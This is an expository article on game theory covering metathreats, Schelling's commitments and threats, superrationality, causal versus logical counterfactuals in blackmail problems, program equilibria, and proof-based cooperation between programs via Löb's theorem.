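# Metathreats and logical counterfactuals in game theory

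## Games, threats and players who can read each other

A metathreat is a threat aimed at the rule another party uses to respond, rather than at any single action. For example, a shopkeeper who tells a rival "cut your prices and I will sell below cost" is making an ordinary threat. It would be a metathreat to say "bind yourself to match every price I set, up or down, or I will sell below cost".

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Kosoy (2015), in *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, formalised the idea of metathreats, summarising discussions with a colleague she calls Scott. She wanted a general account of how players should act when each can inspect how the other decides. In that setting, a player can threaten to punish anybody who does not play a certain strategy, then anybody who fails to make the same threat, and so on,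 until two players have blackmailed each other into an outcome worse than one they could have had. Kosoy's metathreat hierarchy limits this series of threats to a chosen number of levels and computes what the players then do. Nobody has yet fully worked out how good the result is for them, or what sort of reasoner would reach it.

### Two games

A game in normal form consists of some players, a list of actions for each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The payoff measures how much the player wants the resulting outcome, counting everything the player cares about.

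In the prisoner's dilemma, two players, here called Row and Column, each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Row's payoff comes first in each cell. The payoffs come from a contest that Hofstadter (1985) describes in *Metamagical Themas*, where they were in dollars.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

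In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. The table below uses the same four numbers but swaps the lowest two, so if the other driver keeps going, swerving (1) is now better than crashing (0).

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Row goes straight | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

A pure strategy is a single action. A mixed strategy gives each action a probability, and the player picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, instead interprets the probabilities as the other players' uncertainty about the player's choice, so the player need not randomize.

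A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, in which both players defect, because defecting yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Chicken has two equilibria in pure strategies, with one driver swerving and the other going straight, and a third in which both randomise. If Column swerves one time in three, Row expects 5/3 from either action and has no reason to prefer one. When both drivers swerve one time in three, they crash four times in nine.

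An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is inefficient, since both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. In Chicken only the crash is inefficient, and the players disagree about which of the three efficient outcomes to have. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* treats avoiding inefficient outcomes and choosing among efficient ones as separate problems. Players can avoid mutual defection by committing to cooperate if and only if the others do. Choosing among efficient outcomes is a bargaining problem, and commitments can make it worse when both players use them to try to force the outcome they prefer.

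A correlated outcome is a probability distribution over combinations of actions, which the players could not always produce by randomising separately. Suppose both drivers see the same coin flip. On heads, Row goes straight and Column swerves, and on tails they do the reverse. They never crash, and each has an expected payoff of 3, compared with 5/3 in the equilibrium where they randomise independently. Neither gains by departing from this plan while the other follows it.

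### Commitments, threats, promises and warnings

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asks how a buyer could get a house for $16,000 when the seller knows he values it at $20,000. The buyer might make an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Once the seller sees the bet, he can only take the offer or lose the sale. The buyer gains by giving up the freedom to pay more, but only because the seller can see that he gave it up. If the seller has already bound himself to accept no less than $19,000, the bet leads to no sale.

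A conditional commitment is a binding rule that makes a player's action depend on what another player does or on how that player decides. A threat is one kind of conditional commitment. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) defines a threat as a player's statement that, if the other player acts a certain way, he will do something he would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. If he would want to do it anyway, Schelling suggests calling the statement a warning. For example, it is a warning to tell a trespasser that one will call the police, but a threat to tell him that one will shoot.

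A threat need not hurt its target more than it hurts the person who makes it. Schelling's example is a man who threatens to blow his brains out over someone's new suit unless he gets the last slice of toast. If he has really left himself no choice, he gets the toast, just as if he had threatened to throw his scrambled eggs. In *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, Slantchev (2014) also rejects the view that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more.

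Promises are harder to define. Defining a promise as a commitment that the other player welcomes does not work in one of Schelling's games. Row wants Column to choose the second of two options and threatens to punish the first. The threat alone fails because Column would get 1 from the punishment but 0 from Row's preferred reply to the second option. Row must also promise to reply kindly to the second option. Column then complies and receives 4. Column welcomes the promise once the threat is in place, but would have received 5 if Row had been unable to make it, because the threat would have been useless. Schelling concludes that threat and promise are best seen as two aspects of one tactic.

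In the prisoner's dilemma, the first half of the rule "I cooperate if you cooperate and defect if you defect" is a promise, because keeping it means accepting a payoff of 3 when defecting would yield 5. The second half is only a warning by Schelling's test, because defecting against a defector yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. In Chicken, "if you go straight, so will I" is a threat, because carrying it out yields 0 when swerving would yield 1. Kosoy uses "threat" more loosely, even where the punishment is ordinary defection, and "metathreat" follows her usage. A metathreat is any conditional commitment that responds to the other players' conditional commitments, whether or not carrying out the punishment lowers the punisher's payoff.

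### When the other player can read how you decide

Schelling's buyer needs his bet because the seller cannot see how he makes decisions. Transparent players read each other's decision procedures before acting. In Kosoy's version, each player knows the other's source code.

Reading how someone decides differs from knowing what they will do. Diffractor, in *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, points out that the former may well be easier, since it takes only access to the program, while the latter means running the program to its end. And two players cannot always both manage the latter. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, imagines two robots, Amma and Akua, playing a Ghanaian jumping game in which Amma tries to land on the same foot as Akua and Akua tries to avoid it. Each can see the other's program. If Amma could predict Akua in time, she would match, and if Akua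 could predict Amma in time, she would mismatch, so at least one of them must fail despite having full information. (True randomness changes this. In Diffractor's basic set-up the players can read each other's plans but not each other's random bits.)

Transparency also undermines ordinary best-response reasoning, in which a player compares options while holding the other player's strategy fixed. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) states the assumption behind this, that the others would still have chosen as they did if this player had chosen differently. Diffractor calls the assumption "extremely questionable" for players with access to each other's minds. Suppose Column cooperates only with players whose procedure leads them to cooperate. By best-response reasoning, Row should defect and collect 5 from a cooperating Column, but that outcome can never happen. Row gets 1 with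 a procedure that defects and 3 with one that cooperates. In Chicken, a driver who reads that the other always gives a best response can throw the steering wheel out of the window and get 5, leaving the best-responder with 1.

Gibbard thinks it plainly foolish, as a general rule, to rate each action by how the other player would respond if they foresaw it, because each player then acts as though moving first. In Chicken, going straight would be worth 5 under this rule, since the other driver would swerve, and swerving would be worth 1, since the other driver would go straight. Both drivers therefore go straight and get 0.

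### Superrationality

Hofstadter made an older proposal for players in identical positions. For a June 1983 column, he asked twenty friends to each send a single letter, C or D, to play in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. If everyone sent C, each would get $57; if everyone sent D, $19. Hofstadter argued that if reasoning leads to an answer, it leads every rational person in the same situation to the same answer, so only the all-C and all-D outcomes are possible, and all-C pays more. Randomising does not help, at least with two players. If both cooperate with the same probability p, each player's expected payoff is 1 + 3p − p², which is largest at p = 1. He called people superrational if they reason this way, expect the others to do so, expect the others to expect it, and so on. Most of his friends were not superrational. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, the six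 cooperators got $15 each, and Hofstadter thought that some of the six had cooperated for the wrong reasons.

The argument depends on symmetry. Fourny says superrational players consider only the diagonal of the table, the cells where both do the same thing. If Row and Column have different options and different payoffs, they cannot do the same thing. In one of Fourny's examples, one cell gives Row 6 and Column 8, and another gives Row 8 and Column 5. Neither cell is better for both players, and asking what someone just like oneself would do doesn't tell them which to choose. Hofstadter left no general theory, as Demski notes in *Superrationality*; he worked from the prisoner's dilemma and other particular cases. Kosoy set out to fill this gap.

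Fourny fills it differently, for games with pure strategies and no tied payoffs. The method removes every outcome that gives some player less than that player could guarantee alone, recalculates the guarantees from the remaining outcomes, and repeats. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting guarantees 1, which removes the two cells containing a 0. Cooperating then guarantees 3, which removes mutual defection. Fourny proves that a surviving outcome is unique and Pareto efficient, and in symmetric games it agrees with Hofstadter's answer. Sometimes no outcome survives, as in the Chicken table above. Swerving guarantees 1, which removes the crash. Going straight then guarantees 5, but no remaining outcome gives both drivers 5.

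### Two kinds of "what if"

In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bonanno traces the disagreement over superrationality to the players' beliefs. If a choice is rational when it is optimal given one's preferences and beliefs, then it is rational for a player who believes "if I cooperate, so will she, and if I defect, so will she" to cooperate. Critics therefore have to object to the belief itself. They say it implies that one player's choice influences the other's, which is impossible when neither knows what the other has chosen.

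There are two ways to ask what would happen if a player chose otherwise. A causal counterfactual is what would follow if the act were different and everything it does not cause stayed the same. A logical counterfactual is what would follow if a fixed decision procedure had a different output, in the player and in every copy or prediction of that player. In the prisoner's dilemma between identical players, causal counterfactuals favour defecting, which gives a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Logical counterfactuals favour cooperating, because both players make the same choice and each gets 3 by cooperating or 1 by defecting. However, logical counterfactuals are difficult to define exactly.

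Hofstadter and Gibbard both use arithmetic examples but draw opposite conclusions. Hofstadter argues that rational players will make the same choice without communicating, just as two schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13 will both get 39. Gibbard imagines having won prizes of $58 and $67, which he can collect only by correctly stating the total. He trusts his arithmetic, so he accepts that if he is going to conclude that the total is $130, then it is $130. But it would be absurd to write $130 because it is more than $125. The conditional is a sound prediction but gives him no reason to choose that answer. Likewise, a driver in Chicken can accept "if I am going to go straight, he expects it" without accepting "if I were to go straight, he would expect it, and swerve".

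Gibbard's objection is strongest when players predict each other only from a shared theory of what is rational. It is weaker when they can read each other's source code, because even on a strictly causal view, if Row's program had been different before Column read it, Column would have read a different program. Kosoy therefore offers two interpretations of her hierarchy. In one, causal reasoners rewrite themselves into programs that their opponents can predict. In the other, players don't rewrite themselves but ask what would logically follow if their own procedure chose a different strategy.

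## When a threat pays: causal and logical evaluation

Suppose a game has two players, a threatener and a target. The threatener moves first and either demands 2 from the target or does nothing. If she makes the demand, he either gives her the 2 or refuses. If he refuses, she can either punish him, which makes him lose 10 and her lose 1, or do nothing.

| | Threatener gets | Target gets |
|---|---|---|
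| She makes no demand | 0 | 0 |
| He pays | 2 | −2 |
| He refuses and she lets it drop | 0 | 0 |
| He refuses and she punishes him | −1 | −10 |

How much a threatener can get from her target depends on who can make binding commitments and on what the target holds fixed when he compares paying with refusing. Causal and logical counterfactuals hold different things fixed, so they can give opposite answers about whether he should pay.

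### Who can commit

If neither player can commit, the threat is empty. Once he has refused, she gets −1 if she punishes him and 0 if she doesn't, so she doesn't punish him. He can predict this, so he refuses and loses nothing.

Solving the game from the last move backwards gives a subgame perfect equilibrium. The economist Reinhard Selten required players to choose well at every decision point, including those they never reach. Nash equilibrium alone would not rule the threat out. If he plans to pay and she plans to punish any refusal, neither gains by switching plans. He would get −10 instead of −2 by refusing, and she never has to punish him because he always pays. Selten's requirement removes this equilibrium because she would not want to punish him if he did refuse.

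In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare calls a threat credible if the threatener would want to carry it out, and capable if carrying it out would leave the target worse off than complying. The threat in this game is capable but not credible. Zagare criticizes the classical theory of nuclear deterrence for being unclear on this point. To explain why the superpowers never fought, theorists had to assume that each side was rational when being deterred and irrational when threatening mutual destruction.

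Now suppose only the threatener can commit. She binds herself to punish a refusal and shows him that she has done so. He loses 2 if he pays and 10 if he refuses, so he pays. She gets 2 and never has to spend the 1 on punishing him.

This result is compatible with subgame perfection because her commitment changes the last step of the game. If she signs a contract to forfeit 3 whenever she lets a refusal go, punishing him (−1) becomes better for her than letting it go (−3). Any forfeit above 1 would work. Schelling compares such a commitment to the "last clear chance" in accident law, because it leaves only the other party able to prevent the damage. He adds that no threat is too large if the target believes it, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Threatening a loss of 100, for example, would also get her 2.

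According to *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009), questions like these helped produce modern game theory. Most game theorists of the 1950s studied what groups of players could achieve by cooperating, and so assumed away the problem of how people commit to threats and promises. Selten and John Harsanyi later credited Schelling with being the first to show how much depends on whether players can make firm commitments.

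If only the target can commit, he doesn't need to, because the threatener's threat is as empty as it was when neither could. His commitment matters when she can also commit but he does so first. Once she sees that he is bound to refuse, she would get −1 by committing to punish him and 0 by staying quiet, so she stays quiet. Schelling gives several examples. Police officers carry numbered tickets that they cannot erase, so an officer who writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver can no longer let him off. Some trucks carry signs saying that the driver cannot control the alarm and locks. A target can also make himself hard to reach, since a kidnapper cannot collect a ransom from relatives he cannot contact. But the threatener has to know about these defences before she commits. Schelling points out that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the sender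 is already bound to the threat.

Finally, each player might commit without knowing that the other has. He is then bound to refuse and she is bound to punish refusal, so she gets −1 and he gets −10. Schelling imagines people bargaining by letter, where an offer binds its author when signed but the other party learns of it only when it arrives.

The risk of this outcome may not deter her from committing. If she thinks there is a probability q that he has already bound himself, committing is worth 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q to her, which is positive whenever q is below two thirds. If her committed threat fails, both players want to undo the commitment before she carries it out. Schelling notes that they may still be unable to, because different ways of undoing it lead to different outcomes and the players disagree about which one they want.

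### What the target holds fixed

Suppose the threatener has committed, the target has not, and the threat has arrived. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives causal decision theory the slogan "Choose the action with the best causal effect." Nothing the target does now can cause the threat not to have been made, so he compares −2 for paying with −10 for refusing, and pays. He may well wish he had bound himself beforehand to refuse. If that would have prevented the threat, it would have been worth giving up as much as 2 to do so.

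The comparison changes if she decided whether to threaten him by predicting what he would do, perhaps by reading his source code. With logical counterfactuals, her prediction varies with the output of his decision procedure. If the procedure outputs "pay", she expects to gain 2 from the threat, so she makes it and he loses 2. If it outputs "refuse", she expects to lose 1, so she makes no threat and he loses nothing. Refusing is therefore better for him than paying by 2, whereas it was worse by 8 in the causal comparison.

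The two calculations use the same payoffs but differ on whether the threat would still have been made if the target were going to refuse. A causal reasoner who could choose his policy before the threatener read it would also choose to refuse. The two kinds of reasoner disagree only when the threat has already arrived and the target has not committed to a policy.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that a reasoner should ask which output of their own decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. One of their test cases is mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only the victim can stop it, and only by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. She predicts her victim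 perfectly and runs the program if and only if she predicts that he will pay. Running it sends him a letter. The question is whether he should pay when he receives one.

A causal reasoner pays, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows this, so she runs the program. A functional reasoner refuses, because he compares what happens if his decision procedure leads him to pay with what happens if it leads him to refuse. In the first case, she almost certainly blackmails him and he loses $1,000. In the second, he almost certainly never hears from her.

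Yudkowsky and Soares write the causal rule as choosing the action a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x), where V is the payoff, x is what the player has observed, and "do" marks the causal counterfactual in which the action is a. The functional rule instead uses a logical counterfactual in which the decision procedure gives the output a for input x. The player uses the observation to identify which output to vary but does not otherwise condition on it. So a victim who has received the letter still takes into account the possibility that it would not have been sent.

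He also refuses when the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose that she wrongly predicts payment from a refuser with probability 0.0009. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, and paying costs $1,000. The break-even error rate is 0.1%, above which he should pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which he pays, but refusing would then cost only $110. They presumably meant 0.11%, which gives $1,100.)

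The logical comparison is easy to confuse with evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. An evidential reasoner pays the mechanical blackmailer too, because the letter has already settled that the program is running. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) separates the two approaches with a different case. An automated stock trader faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who knows whether the scandal has happened and can predict the trader may send it a message asking for $100 million. He sends the message only if there is no scandal and the trader will pay, or if there is a scandal and the trader will refuse.

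Once the message arrives, an evidential reasoner pays, because paying would mean that there is no scandal. But a policy of paying costs about $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for refusing, because the trader's policy doesn't affect whether there is a scandal. Logical evaluation therefore favours refusing, as causal evaluation does. Logical evaluation counts a correlation between an event and the player's decision only when the event depends on the decision procedure, as a prediction of that procedure does.

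### Refusing with the letter in hand

The obvious objection to the functional answer concerns the rare victim who gets the letter anyway. He knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that the program is running. He can lose $1,000 or $1,000,000, and he chooses the larger loss. A causal theorist can agree that it is useful to be known as someone who refuses, but only because of what the blackmailer believes before she acts. Once she has acted, refusing only adds to the damage. Schelling's advice about timing fits this view, since he tells targets to display their obstinacy before the threatener commits.

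Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the victim does badly in this case, but they judge the policy of refusing by its average result across all the cases in which a blackmailer might have considered him. A refuser loses $1,000,000 nine times in ten thousand and otherwise loses nothing. A causal reasoner would want to adopt the same policy in advance and would pay to bind himself to it. A functional reasoner doesn't need to buy the commitment, because he already acts as he would have bound himself to act. He also doesn't want to switch to causal reasoning when the letter comes, because someone who would switch then would pay, and the blackmailer would have predicted it.

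They also answer the charge that the case merely rewards irrational people. They grant that no theory can do well against someone who punishes people for holding it, but the blackmailer responds only to whether her victim will pay, not to how he decides. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in it, and they know of no fair problem in which functional decision theory does worse than its rivals. They have not managed to define fairness precisely, so their claim covers only the cases they have tried.

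They concede that refusing here is an odd conclusion, and that enough odd conclusions might be a reason to expect the theory to fail some test nobody has thought of yet. A critic could say that the functional reasoner is deluded in thinking he controls the past. They reply that both theories require imagining impossible things. In a deterministic world, a causal reasoner imagines doing something other than what he will do, and imagines a perfect predictor getting it wrong. The functional reasoner imagines having seen something other than what he saw.

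This reply shows that causal reasoning has a similar difficulty, but not that the functional reasoner is right to refuse. The two sides largely agree about which policy does best on average. They disagree about whether that makes it rational to follow the policy when the agent can see that doing so will be disastrous, and calculating average payoffs cannot settle this.

### Would anyone threaten a player who refuses?

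Mechanical blackmail suggests a more general argument that nobody will threaten a player who evaluates policies logically. It has three premises:

1. A threatener makes a threat only if she predicts that the target will pay.
2. Her prediction depends on the target's policy.
3. She does not fix her own policy before taking his into account.

If these are all true, a target whose policy is to refuse receives no threats and loses nothing, while a target who pays loses 2.

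Threateners probably don't always wait until they expect payment. In the game above, the threatener gains 2 if the target pays and loses 1 if he refuses, so a threat is worth making if she thinks the chance of payment is above one in three. The mechanical blackmailer would gain $1,000 or lose $1,000,000, so she needs to be about 99.9% sure of payment. In an earlier version of the case by Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher demands $100 million and risks losing at least $150 million. He would need to be at least 60% sure if he cared only about the average result, but they make him very averse to risk so that he acts only when he is quite sure. Refusing protects a target best against threateners who have a lot to lose. A threatener who would lose little by carrying out her threat may make it even if she thinks the target will probably refuse.

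Some people will make threats whatever they predict, perhaps because they are vengeful, bad at predicting, or building a reputation. Schelling describes threateners who carry out a threat at a loss to make their later threats more believable. In this game, a single later payment of 2 more than covers the loss from punishing one refuser.

Suppose a share r of threateners threaten everyone, and the rest threaten only people who will pay. A target who always pays loses 2. A target who always refuses loses 10 with probability r, or 10r on average. Refusing is better only when r is below 0.2. The average loss from refusing is 1 at r = 0.1 and 3 at r = 0.3.

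The break-even share is the demand divided by the harm, so a threatener can lower it by demanding less or threatening something worse. If she threatens a loss of 100, the share falls to 0.02. This qualifies Schelling's remark that a threat cannot be too large. A larger threat gains nothing from a target who would have paid anyway, but it can make paying the better policy for someone who would otherwise have refused. But paying may attract more threats. If a reputation for paying brings a target three demands instead of one, paying costs him 6, and with the original harm of 10 he should refuse if r is below 0.6.

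The threatener can also mispredict the target's policy. Suppose the threatener misreads a refuser as a payer, or a payer as a refuser, with the same probability e. A refuser loses 10e on average and a payer loses 2(1 − e), so refusing is better while e is below one sixth. The argument therefore holds even with an imperfect predictor, as long as the predictor is right more than five times in six.

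It also requires that she predict this particular target. If she knows only that most people pay, his own refusal will not change her estimate, and she will make the threat either way. Under logical evaluation he should then pay, provided that other people's decisions don't depend on the same procedure as his. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction between a predictor, who models how an agent decides, and a disease that happens to be correlated with the agent's choices. Players who can read each other's source code meet this requirement much more easily than strangers do.

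The remaining premise is that the threatener adjusts her policy to his. In mechanical blackmail this is true by stipulation, since she runs the program if and only if she predicts payment. If she ran it regardless, functional decision theory would tell the victim to pay, because refusing would no longer keep her away. But she can choose her policy too. Here are the payoffs in the original game if she has two policies to choose from and he has two, with hers first in each cell:

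| | Target pays if threatened | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| She threatens only those she expects to pay | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |
| She threatens regardless and punishes refusals | 2, −2 | −1, −10 |

If a target will refuse whatever the threatener does, she does best by threatening only people she expects to pay. If she will threaten regardless, he does best by paying. Both combinations are Nash equilibria. The argument for refusing depends on treating the target's policy as settled and the threatener's as a response to it, which selects the equilibrium that is better for him. But she could equally argue that her policy is settled, and that a target who knows she will threaten regardless will pay.

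He might try to do better by paying only those who threaten regardless. If he can recognise them, and they make up a tenth of all threateners, he loses 0.2 on average, compared with 1 if he always refuses and 2 if he always pays. But the other threateners now have a reason to start threatening regardless, and if they all do, he loses 2 again. The share r therefore depends partly on his own policy and cannot be treated as fixed.

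A defender of refusing can use this point to argue that if someone threatens regardless only because she expects targets to give in to people who do so, refusing her as well removes her reason. The relevant r includes only those who would still make threats if the target never paid, and that share may be much smaller than it would be if he sometimes gave in. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred version of the theory chooses a whole policy instead of a single action, which as far as they can tell matters only when there are several agents. A target using that version can decide in advance which kinds of threatener to pay.

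However, a threatener who reasons in the same way can decide not to be deterred by targets who refuse for this reason. She expects some of them to give in once they read that she will not change her mind, just as a target who refuses expects some threateners to give up once they read that he will not change his. Each player can use logical evaluation to find the best policy given how the other responds to it, but this does not determine which of them responds to the other. If both settle on a policy before reading the other's, she gets −1 and he gets −10, as when neither could see the other's commitment.

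## Conditional commitments between programs

If a threatener and a target each commit without seeing the other's commitment, they can end up with the worst outcome for both. They can avoid this in a program game, where they still commit at the same time, but each commits to a program that reads the other's program before it acts.

### The program game

Any game in normal form can be modified so that each player writes a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the source code of the other players' programs and outputs an action, and the players get the payoffs that the original game assigns to those actions.

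Kosoy calls her version the self-modification game because she has in mind causal reasoners who rewrite themselves before their opponents read them. She fixes a number t, and each player chooses a string of t bits. The string is a program that takes the other players' strings as input, runs for t steps, possibly flipping coins, and outputs a choice. The time limit stops two programs from waiting for each other forever. Since there are finitely many strings, this is an ordinary game with a very large number of strategies. A player's payoff for a combination of strings is their average payoff over the coin flips.

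Researchers have invented this kind of game several times. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, find the same basic idea in McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988). Its solution is usually called a program equilibrium, a term from Tennenholtz (2004). A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

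Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate the idea with two charitable funds that each have $10,000 to give away. Both value a dollar spent on global warming at 2, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town at 3. Each fund gets 40,000 if both give to global warming and 30,000 if both clean up their own towns. If one cleans up its town while the other gives to global warming, the first gets 50,000 and the other gets 20,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but if each fund publishes the program that allocates its money, one program can make its donation depend on the other fund's program.

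The players in a program game can be perfectly ordinary causal reasoners, since Column's program will read whatever program Row submits.

### Cooperating only with copies

The simplest cooperative program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. To make this comparison, the program needs access to its own source code. If the computer does not supply it, a programmer can use quining, in which the program reconstructs its source code from a template it contains. Kosoy calls her version a "cliquebot". Since all her programs have exactly t digits, hers checks only whether the other program begins with a certain sequence and ignores the remaining digits.

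Suppose Row and Column both submit this program. Each program finds a match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If Row submits anything else, Column's program defects. Row then gets 1 if her new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. The same holds for Column. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the two copies are in equilibrium.

Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If Column submits a program that always defects, Row can do no better than to submit one too. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that every pure Nash equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium of the program game, because players can always submit programs that ignore their input.

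The copy-matching program does not reason about payoffs. It would cooperate with its copy even in a game where cooperating was disastrous. The players do all the reasoning when they choose which program to submit. Conitzer and Oesterheld think this may be the right view for people who design such programs, but they would also like a theory of how the program itself should reason.

### What programs can enforce

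Copy-matching can enforce much more than mutual cooperation. How much more depends on how badly the other players can hurt each player. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the others can hold her to when she gives her best response. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst Column can do to Row is defect, and Row's best response then yields 1. In Chicken, the worst Column can do is go straight, and Row then swerves and also gets 1. Payoffs are individually rational if every player gets at least her minimax value. They are feasible if some combination of strategies in the original game produces them.

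Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, as they do a similar result about repeated games. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) state its assumptions in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Players may submit only programs from a restricted set, which avoids the problem of programs that never stop. The programs can randomise, but only independently, so "feasible" excludes outcomes that need a shared coin.

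The proof extends the copy-matching idea. Pick strategies that produce the payoffs you want, and write a program for each player that contains the following rule:

1. If every other player has submitted the expected program, play your part of the chosen strategies.
2. If one player has submitted something else, play your part of the punishment that holds that player to her minimax value.

A player who departs from this plan faces a punishment that depends only on the fact that she departed, so she gets at most her minimax value. Following the plan would have given her at least that much. Conversely, no equilibrium can give a player less than her minimax value. With two players, this holds because each can submit a program that ignores the other and plays the mixed strategy that guarantees her that value.

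Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet (2010), in *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, prove a similar result for two-player games using abstract commitment devices instead of computer programs. A device determines what its owner does based on the device the other player chose. They define the devices so that two can refer to each other without circularity, and each player can also decline to commit and play the original game. Players can still achieve every feasible and individually rational payoff in equilibrium, this time including those that need correlated actions.

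The players can correlate their actions without a shared coin by choosing their devices at random. In Chicken, suppose each driver has a "heads" and a "tails" version of the same device and picks one with equal probability. If the versions match, Row goes straight and Column swerves; if they differ, Column goes straight and Row swerves. Neither driver can change the odds by favouring one version, because the other driver's random choice keeps them at one half, as a shared coin would.

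Conditional commitments can therefore enforce any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold her to, including some very unequal ones. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which Column always cooperates and Row cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, Row gets 3.8 and Column gets 1.8. Column accepts this because Row's program defects against any other program, which would leave him with at most 1. Row could go as far as cooperating only one time in three, which would give him exactly 1 and her 4⅓.

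The theorem also does not settle the dispute between the threatener and the target. His minimax value is −2, the cost of paying, and hers is 0, which is what she gets if he always refuses. The outcome where he pays and the outcome where she makes no demand are therefore both program equilibria. The two players can still clash if each writes a program for the equilibrium they prefer. Each program then detects a mismatch, so hers demands payment, his refuses, and hers punishes the refusal.

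Some game theorists welcome the range of possible outcomes because it includes the efficient ones. Oesterheld has mixed feelings, since the range also includes outcomes in which a player does hardly better than if everyone else were trying to hurt them. Having more equilibria also makes it harder for players to coordinate on one.

These results depend on how much information the programs have about each other. Duclaux and colleagues consider programs that receive only partial information. They prove that if each player can always replace her program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action she chooses, the pure equilibria produce only the pure Nash outcomes of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection, because a player could replace a cooperative program with a lookalike that defects, and the opponent's program could not respond to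 the change.

### Cooperation by proof

Cooperation that depends on matching source code is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives an example in which someone adds a comment to the program. The comment doesn't change what the program does, but the original now defects against it. The same thing happens if one player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Players can agree on the exact text if they talk beforehand, but probably not if they write their programs separately.

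Checking for a smaller piece of shared text is no safer. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. As he remembers it, the winning program contained the word but defected anyway.

A better program would respond to what the other program does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihaly Barasz and five colleagues, proposed one called FairBot. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about what programs do.

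As long as the axioms prove only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot. It never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so its owner never gets 0. An opponent of FairBot gets 3 if FairBot finds a proof, because the opponent must then be cooperating, and at most 1 if FairBot finds none, so two FairBots would be in equilibrium if they cooperated with each other.

It isn't obvious that two FairBots will cooperate. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and the other's action depends on a search for a proof about the first. If each program ran the other instead of searching for a proof, neither would ever finish. One might expect both searches to fail, so that both programs defect.

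They do cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. For any statement S, the theorem says that if Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true", then it also proves S. This is surprising because the axioms seem like they should be able to prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for every S. If they could, Löb's theorem would let them prove every statement, including false ones. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, is the special case in which S is a contradiction.

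Here is how the theorem applies to two FairBots, which may be written quite differently:

1. From the source code, Peano arithmetic can prove that the first FairBot cooperates if "the second cooperates" is provable, and that the second cooperates if "the first cooperates" is provable.
2. Suppose "both cooperate" is provable. Then "the first cooperates" and "the second cooperates" are each provable.
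3. By step 1, both programs then cooperate. So Peano arithmetic can prove "if 'both cooperate' is provable, then both cooperate".
4. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "both cooperate".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both do.

Step 4 needs the most explanation. To prove Löb's theorem, logicians construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Suppose L is provable. Then one can prove both that L is provable and that "if L is provable, then S", since the latter is equivalent to L. Together these give a proof of S, and by the theorem's assumption S is then true. So if L is provable, S is true. Peano arithmetic can carry out this argument, so it can prove "if L is provable, then S". That statement is equivalent to L, so L is provable, and S follows.

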